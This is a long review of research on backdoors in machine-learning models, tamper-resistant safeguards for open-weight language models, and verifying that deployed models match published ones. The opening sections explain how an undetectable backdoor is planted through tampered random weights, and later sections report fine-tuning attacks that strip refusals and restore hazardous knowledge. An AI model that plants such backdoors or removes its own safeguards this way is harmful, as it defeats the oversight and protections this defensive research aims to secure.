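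If the bank can only send the model questions, the theorem covers every model. The firm adds a check that treats part of each application as a digital signature and changes the decision when the signature is valid. The bank can't forge a signature, so it will never come across an input that triggers the check. This construction doesn't hide the check, so someone with the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't trigger it.

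If the bank has the weights, the theorem covers only two kinds of network. Both have a single layer of units between input and output, and the weights leading into that layer are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights that combine the units into a decision. In the first kind, each unit computes a cosine:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, the g's and b's are random, and the w's come from training. The second kind uses a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For the cosine networks, these are the lattice problems behind much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

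The firm tampers only with the random numbers. It picks the g's so that adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose three units contribute −0.9, +0.2 and +0.2 to the sum. The total is −0.5, so the model rejects the application. Adding the key changes the contributions to +0.9, −0.2 and −0.2, so the total becomes +0.5 and the model approves the application. The altered g's look random to anyone who can't solve the lattice problem.

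Repeating the training would not reveal the backdoor. If the bank used the published data and the firm's random numbers, it would get exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers itself, or that several parties generate them jointly.

### How far the theorem reaches

The backdoor in the cosine networks has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key gives its owner no real advantage, because people without it can efficiently find changes that work even better. The proof also requires the weights to follow a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. So it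 doesn't cover a chatbot, whose many layers all change during training.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some deep networks can contain a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly detect. Whoever holds the key to the backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which nobody else can feasibly do. The proof requires the first layer to be random, stay fixed during training and compress n inputs into m numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, or roughly 10 percent if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold.

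Other researchers have extended the 2022 theorem to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far too slow for real models. Their result also requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs. It is therefore still unknown whether a practical backdoor in a chatbot could escape every inspection. Experiments are needed to measure how often auditors find cruder backdoors.

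One common kind of backdoor offers the attacker less protection. The attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data and labels them with the desired answer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if a model can learn the trigger rule from such labels, a defender can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training with the same number of labeled examples. In tests, four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights learned simple secret rules, which the defender could also recover, but neither the models nor the defender learned cryptographically hard rules.

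But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, so this doesn't help someone who only suspects a backdoor. It also doesn't apply if the attacker tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

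The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, and then the sum of the two answers, 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost always be correct, even if the program gives a wrong answer when asked for 37 + 45 directly.

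A similar method works for a model whose correct scores are close to a linear function of the inputs. To score an applicant, the user generates many random pairs of made-up applicants, each pair lying on a straight line with the real one. The user runs the model on each pair, extrapolates along the line to estimate the real applicant's score, and takes the median of the estimates. The model never scores the real applicant, so a backdoor planted for that person has no effect.

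This method requires the model to be much more accurate than the final score needs to be. In the basic version, if there are n features and the final score may be off by at most δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 15 features and a permitted error of 0.1, that is about 0.0003. The method also assumes that applicants are spread evenly over the range of possible inputs, which real applicants seldom are. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. All of them require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, and nobody has shown that the correct answers to the questions people ask a chatbot do.

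None of these methods requires the weights. The user only needs to be able to send the model questions, so this protection works for secret models as well as published ones.

### Accountability without disclosure

Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing code isn't sufficient for accountability, partly because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and the code of a machine learning system reveals only the learning method. People also can't tell whether the published rule decided their own case. If a program picks people by lottery, an official can rerun it until it picks the names they want, and the result will still be consistent with the published code. Some systems also change after every decision,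 so the published version is out of date before anyone has read it.

An agency can prove certain facts about a secret rule without disclosing it. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule from outsiders but lets them detect any later change. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues want such tools to establish that the agency fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, applied the same rule to everyone, and had no control over any random choices. They call this procedural regularity and show how it could work for the lottery that awards some US immigration visas.

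The strongest reply is that an agency can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. Kroll and colleagues accept this and say that showing a rule is good policy is a separate task. But the public can hardly take part in that task without knowing the rule. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Kroll and colleagues cite, consider transparency essential for systems that score people.

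Proofs of this kind also cover only the properties that designers thought to build in. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that an oversight body may be unable to verify a property that the designers didn't plan for. People who have the code and weights can investigate questions that nobody considered during design. They can also use stronger methods than outsiders who see only inputs and outputs. Kroll and colleagues describe looking only at inputs and outputs as the least powerful way to examine a system.

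The risk that people will game a published rule also varies. Kroll and colleagues note that people can't easily game a rule based on measures that are hard to change, such as annual income, so an agency gives up less by disclosing such a rule.

Their argument is convincing on whether an agency followed its rule, where a proof is better evidence than a published file, but much weaker on whether the rule is good. Because journalists knew Amsterdam's threshold, they could argue that the city had set it too low. If the threshold had been secret, a proof that the city had applied the same one to every applicant would have been accurate but would have left the fault hidden.

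## Laboratory tests of models built to resist modification

Theory sets limits on what developers can achieve by slowing down retraining, but researchers need experiments to find out how much work it takes to alter a real model and how well other kinds of defense work. They build a model to resist modification, attack it themselves or let others attack it, and measure how much training it takes to undo the protection.

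These experiments use one of two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful questions that it could still answer. Other methods try to leave the model without the knowledge needed to answer them, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals gains nothing.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, was the first defense to report strong results against a wide range of attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearse the attack while they train the model. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, fine-tune a copy of it on harmful material for 64 steps, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. Then they adjust the original so that the same attack would have achieved less. To suppress knowledge, they repeat this for 750 rounds with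 varying attacks. In each round, the training tries to minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the attacks. L_TR is high if the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain is high if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or if its internal activity drifts from the original's. The two λ's set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set the λ for safety to four times the λ for usefulness.

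The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss. When training rewarded the model for a large error during the attack, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep going. It worked better to reward uncertainty, so that after an attack the model would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 percent and the TAR model 28.1 percent. After 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for erasing knowledge,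 rose from 31.2 percent before the attacks to 64.9 percent after them.

This protection lowered the model's score on unrelated general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, about 64 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks unlike those used in training succeeded, which is a serious weakness when attackers can choose their method.

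### Making harmful retraining damage the model

A developer can also try to make a successful attack useless. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes SEAM, a method that ties harmful and harmless tasks together during training. If someone later retrains the model on harmful material, the resulting changes to its weights also ruin its general abilities. The attacker ends up with either a model that still has most of its safeguards or one that no longer works well.

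That choice no longer applies if the attacker can preserve the model's general abilities while retraining it. The SEAM experiments include several attacks designed with the defense in mind, but leave attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving everything else to future research. Any serious attacker would try this, because a broken model is useless to them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

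TAR and SEAM both start with models that have already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed that material from the data before training. They trained several models from scratch, some with filtering and some without. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are fragments of text, usually words or parts of words.

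Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that another language model drew from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92 percent of documents pass.
2. A small classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on some 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest. It decides whether a document really concerns the dangerous topics or merely uses words such as "pathogen".

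Running the filter took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

The "strong" filter removes every document the keywords flag, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase that used more specialized texts. The "weak" filter is the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it also runs the classifier on flagged documents, and it removed 4.96 percent. The classifier therefore accepted nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase, which suggests that the strong filter also discards a lot of harmless biology.

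The WMDP biology questions are an imperfect test of the models' knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer correctly from the answer choices alone. They also prepared 1,076 questions in a form where the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In this form the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

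O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted learning this material throughout, more than ten times longer than models with defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all, because they had no suppressed knowledge to bring back.

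Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and facts supplied in the prompt.

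How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can look up the facts don't need the model to recite them. But a model might still help them understand and combine what they find. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field uses search results less well than one that has it.

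### Why filtering made no difference to GPT-OSS

OpenAI's results with GPT-OSS, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't have its biology data halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect.

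The simplest explanation is that removing half of the relevant documents is not enough. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, 500 remain in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with two suspicious words and accepted the loss of harmless material.

The comparison is also much less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data and safeguards, whereas GPT-OSS and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, which could obscure a modest effect. The comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's hazard filter because Wallace and colleagues set out to test the halving.

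Model size may also matter, since larger models tend to learn more from each example and the tested version of GPT-OSS has about 120 billion weights. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and works poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They also complain that developers seldom publish how much they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

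The GPT-OSS result is therefore good evidence against halving the data, but it doesn't refute the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in the result, because if halving the biology data barely reduced the model's abilities, an attacker may not quickly gain much by adding more.

### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

Developers of defenses have usually chosen their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, deliberate retraining on harmful examples, and interference with the model's internal activity. For each model and kind of tampering, it tried 40 settings and recorded the most harmful outcome, for a total of 7,560 trials.

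An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that started at 50 percent had to keep at least 45. A model that loses much more than that may comply with every request but give little useful help. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro.

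Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for every model. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. Greater size did not protect Llama 3, which reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion under the same type of attack.

Five of the 21 models had special defenses. TAR did best in the worst case, lowering the score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failures to give answers in the requested format.

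Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven published defenses to three models. They did not test SEAM, but one of the seven, SDD, is related to it and also aims to make harmful retraining degrade the model. With SDD, the two chat models' average harmfulness under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level. Since successful attacks had to stay within the 10 percent limit, the attackers did not face the choice these designs are meant to force, between a harmful model and a capable one.

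The defenses were more useful against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the examples harmful, a defense called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could therefore help when a few harmful examples accidentally get into otherwise harmless training data.

All these scores measure whether a model refuses requests. Hossain and colleagues didn't test models that lack dangerous knowledge, so a high score means only that the model stopped refusing, whether or not its instructions would work.

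### Step counts and the gap between claims and tests

The most direct comparison for knowledge comes from Rosati and colleagues, who tested ten earlier defenses and also proved that retraining can't be slowed securely. They retrained each model until it answered 60 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly or reached 510 steps, and repeated this at several step sizes. The table shows results for five of the models. ELM and RMU are methods for erasing knowledge after training.

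| Model | Score before retraining | Steps to 60% at the slowest speed tried | Steps to 60% at the fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 41% | Not reached | 126 |

TAR lasted only 66 steps at the fastest speed. At the slowest, the model was still at 31 percent after 510 steps, so someone who tested only that speed would have concluded that TAR works. Deep Ignorance lasted longest, but Rosati and colleagues tested it at only the two fastest speeds, and unlike the other models, it is not a version of Llama.

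The 126 steps can be consistent with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because the two experiments measured different things and their results depend on the test as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a single training speed and screened out questions that a model could guess. Rosati and colleagues varied the speed and counted the steps to a fixed score on the original benchmark, where a model can gain points by learning how the questions are written.

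Such differences are common across the field. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps. The different units may explain part of this gap, since 10,000 examples make only 625 steps at 16 examples per step. But Hossain and colleagues, who summarize an earlier version of the same review, give both figures in steps, and the individual cases also suggest a real gap. Outside testers try attacks that the developers didn't think of. Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, so this criticism comes from people who build defenses themselves.

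Methods that try to erase knowledge after training have the worst record. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they tend to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the most advanced methods.

### Does missing knowledge explain the resistance?

Filtering seemed to avoid this problem because the model never learns the material. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argued that not knowing the material doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it slowly.

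They prove this with a very small example. Suppose the input x is always 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model computes a · x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. The error on every example is

½ · (a − 1)²

The slope of this curve at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is correct. The model started with no knowledge of the task, but its design made the task easy to learn.

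They then retrained the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model and its unfiltered counterpart on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5 percent on the questions it was training on and the unfiltered one 68.9 percent, as expected if filtering makes a model harder to retrain. But the filtered model reached 69.3 percent after a change to its weights that took little compute and left all its answers the same. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. At least some of the measured resistance may therefore come from how the weights happen to be arranged.

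This is a serious but limited challenge. The experiment used three runs per model and covered 293 steps, not 10,000. On questions left out of the retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered model 60 percent. With so few runs, that difference is too uncertain to show whether filtering still gave some protection. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues accept that filtering can be useful, but object to treating the absence of knowledge as a guarantee.

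A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a way to strengthen filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers they had to train the model on before it predicted as well as an unfiltered model.

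In a model with 113 million weights, this took about three times as many tokens as filtering alone. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, it took 20 times as many, while erasing the knowledge after training took only 1.5 times as many. General ability barely declined, though the model also got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The growth with size is promising, but the largest model is still tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger models or holds for dangerous subjects. Filtering alone lasted for only 0.10 million tokens and the stronger method for 2.09 million, or about 0.01 percent of the original training text. Every model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked eventually caught up with the unfiltered one.

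### What an attack costs

A twentyfold increase in the training needed to modify a model matters only if the original amount was large enough. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-center processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about half a minute, compared with under two seconds without the extra protection.

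The attack on Deep Ignorance was much larger, but it took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that anyone yet knows whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a real barrier.

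The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of security. A step can involve more or less text and takes more computation on a larger model, and the count leaves out the failed attempts before the successful one. The total money, time and skill an attacker needs is a more informative measure. Only one attacker needs these resources, because others can download the altered model if that attacker publishes it.

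In the experiments, researchers usually start with a ready-made collection of relevant documents, which a real attacker would have to put together. This extra work could be the main strength of filtering, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

Answering 60 percent of the WMDP questions does not necessarily mean a model can help someone make a weapon, which also takes practical laboratory skill and the ability to solve problems as they come up. A defense could therefore keep the score low without preventing real help, and an attack could raise the score without making the model dangerous.

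Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-OSS by assuming an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. On a set of external biology tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available.

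OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release GPT-OSS. Wallace and colleagues had removed the model's safeguards, so the decision depended on how little an attacker would gain over what other models already offered. That gain has to be measured again for each more capable model. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

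## Checking that the running system is the published one

Developers can control who changes a model's official copy, though they can't reliably prevent changes to downloaded copies. The people who depend on the official copy rarely see it running. For example, an applicant may read the city's published benefit model, but the benefits office scores applications on its own computers. To rely on what they have read, applicants need evidence that the office runs the published files and that only authorized people have changed them.

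### One update, from proposal to use

Suppose an analyst retrains the city's model on recent cases and wants to raise the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60. The server accepts changes to the official copy from only a few listed accounts, so the analyst works on a separate copy and submits the new files as a proposal. This restriction prevents strangers and most city staff from changing the official copy, but it doesn't stop someone who steals a listed account. Applicants also have to trust the administrators who control the server and the list.

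A second authorized person then reviews the proposal, and the server rejects any change without that approval. A lone dishonest employee, or a thief with one password, can no longer alter the model. Two employees acting together still can, and so can one whose colleague approves everything without looking. Review works better for code than for weights. A reviewer sees at once that the threshold changed from 0.56 to 0.60, but retraining a large neural network changes nearly every weight a little, and comparing the old and new weights reveals almost nothing about the model's behavior. To check retrained weights, the reviewer has to test the new model or repeat the training.

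After approval, a program computes a hash of each file, a short string calculated from the file's entire contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a different string. There is no publicly known way to construct another file with the same hash. Staff who install the model compute the hash again, and if it doesn't match, the file has been damaged or replaced since the review. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually also replace the hash shown next to it.

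The release manager digitally signs the hashes with a secret key, so an attacker who takes over the download page can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. Applicants have to trust whoever holds the key, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so an attacker could pass off an old model with known faults as the current one.

A dishonest key holder could still sign one model for the public and another for the benefits office. To expose this, the city enters every signed release in a public log that accepts additions but no edits or deletions, and the office's computers install only releases that appear there. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. In a log with a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes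 to prove that a given entry belongs to it. The log can't prevent a bad release, so somebody has to monitor the log. Observers also have to compare final hashes, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

These measures protect files, but whoever runs the server could ignore the approved files and run something else. Attestation is meant to reveal this. As the machine starts, a security chip records the hash of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's device sends data only if the signature is valid and the hashes appear in the public log. Users then depend less on the server's operator and more on the chip's manufacturer. Attestation makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure hardware, often by measuring side effects such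 as timing or by physically tampering with machines.

In the city's case, the applicant's device never contacts the scoring machine, so an auditor would have to check the attestation for applicants. The attestation would cover only the software, not what officials do with the score.

### Signing every part of a model

A model usually consists of many files, and an attacker could change the settings without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a standard for signing all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. The list can include weights, settings, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the city's threshold is in a settings file, changing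 it invalidates the signature just as changing a weight would.

Developers can sign a model with their own key, with a company certificate or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account. With Sigstore, users checking the model specify which account should have signed it and which company confirms the account holder's identity. The developer doesn't have to guard a key for years, but users have to trust that company and the security of the account.

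Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof records that people and machines can read. Such records could help investigators find every model that used a poisoned dataset. For now, a valid signature confirms who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe or that the developer trained it as described.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

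Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, is the best-documented system that combines a public log with attestation. Willison (2024), a software developer, was most impressed by Apple's plan to stop future code changes from breaking users' privacy. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version and record it in an append-only log. Users' devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running software recorded in that log.

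Attestation at startup would mean little if staff could change the software later. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out any interface that would let staff load more software while the server is running or bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. It also requires that attackers be unable to single out a particular user's data.

In October 2024 Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the published versions of the server software, check the log, and run the software in a virtual machine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces rewards of up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. Apple provides source code for only some components, under a limited license, and demonstration models for running requests. Outsiders can therefore investigate how the service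 treats their data, but they can't use the tools to inspect the production model in the same way.

Apple extended the system to Google Cloud in June 2026, so it now has to protect users on machines that another company owns. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger would have to defeat more than one. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the hardware, to make it harder to slip in a compromised machine. It promises to publish all the software binaries, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

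This is close to the read-but-not-write idea, applied to the software around a model. Anyone can inspect the binaries, but only Apple can change them, and each device enforces the rule before it sends any data. Users still have to trust Apple to approve good software, although the log would make it hard for Apple to run a secret version.

Apple planned to introduce the full protections on Google Cloud gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the service was still in preview, and that DigiCert, which issues security certificates, was providing attestation independent of Google's own checks. Google was also previewing cheaper rental machines that had similar protections and used another NVIDIA processor. A city could run its model on such a machine, but it would still need to publish its software and let outsiders check the attestations.

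### Comparing a service's answers with the published weights

Most AI services don't offer attestation, but outsiders can still test them if the weights are public. Companies that sell access to open-weight models can save money by rounding off the weights or by secretly substituting a smaller model. An auditor can send the same questions to the service and to their own copy of the published model, then compare the answers.

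Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies rarely give identical answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared collections of answers. In their simulations, they used 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles as prompts and cut off each continuation after 50 tokens. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where the tokens matched. The distance between two collections is

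distance = matches within A + matches within B − 2 × matches between A and B

where each term is an average over pairs. Suppose answers from the same source match at 8 positions on average and answers from different sources at 7. The distance is 8 + 8 − 14 = 2. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. If fewer than 5 percent of many such splits give a distance of 2 or more, the test flags the service.

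With ten answers per prompt, the test caught rounding or hidden watermarks 77 percent of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test. They tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. Some differed more than a different model would have.

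A detectable difference doesn't prove substitution, because providers often add their own system prompt, which changes the wording of the answers but not the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such prompts to five unaltered models. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected these models 67 percent of the time, and a similar test did so 53 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues instead offered each model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it chose. This method reduced false alarms to 7 percent and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Hidden prompts may therefore explain some of the 11 deviations from 2024.

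Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested for outright substitution of one model for another by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Models differ in the answers they tend to give, and 40 answers were enough to identify the right model from among 94 in 92.5 percent of trials. In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. The survey cost $7.20 and found that 92 endpoints matched the model they advertised.

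One of the four exceptions advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. When Parikh prompted it for its name and maker, two of three replies named Gemma 4. The token counts also pointed to Gemma 4, since models split text into tokens differently. OpenRouter billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as for Gemma 4, while the real Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official model but didn't explain the token counts, and within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Another exception looked like the right model with its reasoning mode turned off. Parikh couldn't resolve the other two.

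Billing records can also expose hidden instructions. OpenRouter charged for 1,247 input tokens when Parikh sent a one-line question to Grok 4.7, and for 12 when he sent the same question to GPT-4o. Most of the difference must be added text, but Parikh couldn't see it or tell whether it came from OpenRouter or the model's developer. Publishing the weights would not have revealed this text.

### How often services substitute models

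Unofficial resellers have a worse record. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. The developers keep these models' weights secret, so Zhang and colleagues had to compare the resellers with the official service.

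*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts that a model consistently recalls the same way, including some it gets wrong, to check which model is running. In controlled trials, this method detected all 155 substitutions that might save a reseller money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 trials of unaltered models. It then found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms didn't match the official service.

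| Study | Services | Endpoints tested | Deviated | What counted as a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Commercial hosts of Llama models, 2024 | 31 | 11 | Any detectable difference in the answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | 11 | A failed identity check |
| Fang and colleagues | Six reseller platforms | 28 | 7 | Too many answers unlike the official service's |
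| Parikh | Hosts of open-weight models, October 2026 | 96 | 4, including one clear substitution | Answers closer to another model's |

These numbers don't show that hosting companies have become more honest since 2024. Parikh's main test can't detect a slightly altered version of the right model, which Gao and colleagues' test was designed to detect. Parikh's second test, which compared each endpoint with others offering the same model, flagged 22 of the 96. Zhang and colleagues tested resellers, which are a different kind of business from the established hosts. They chose these resellers partly for popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to other resellers.

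### Providers who try to avoid detection

A provider can answer most requests honestly and send only some of them to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies developed a test for this in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor runs the published weights on each answer and measures how surprising its tokens are, where an improbable token is more surprising. Each answer receives the score

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / typical variation

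If the claimed model's own answers total 60 on average, with a typical variation of 10, an answer that totals 90 scores 3. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for this shift and counts the answers that still score above 3.

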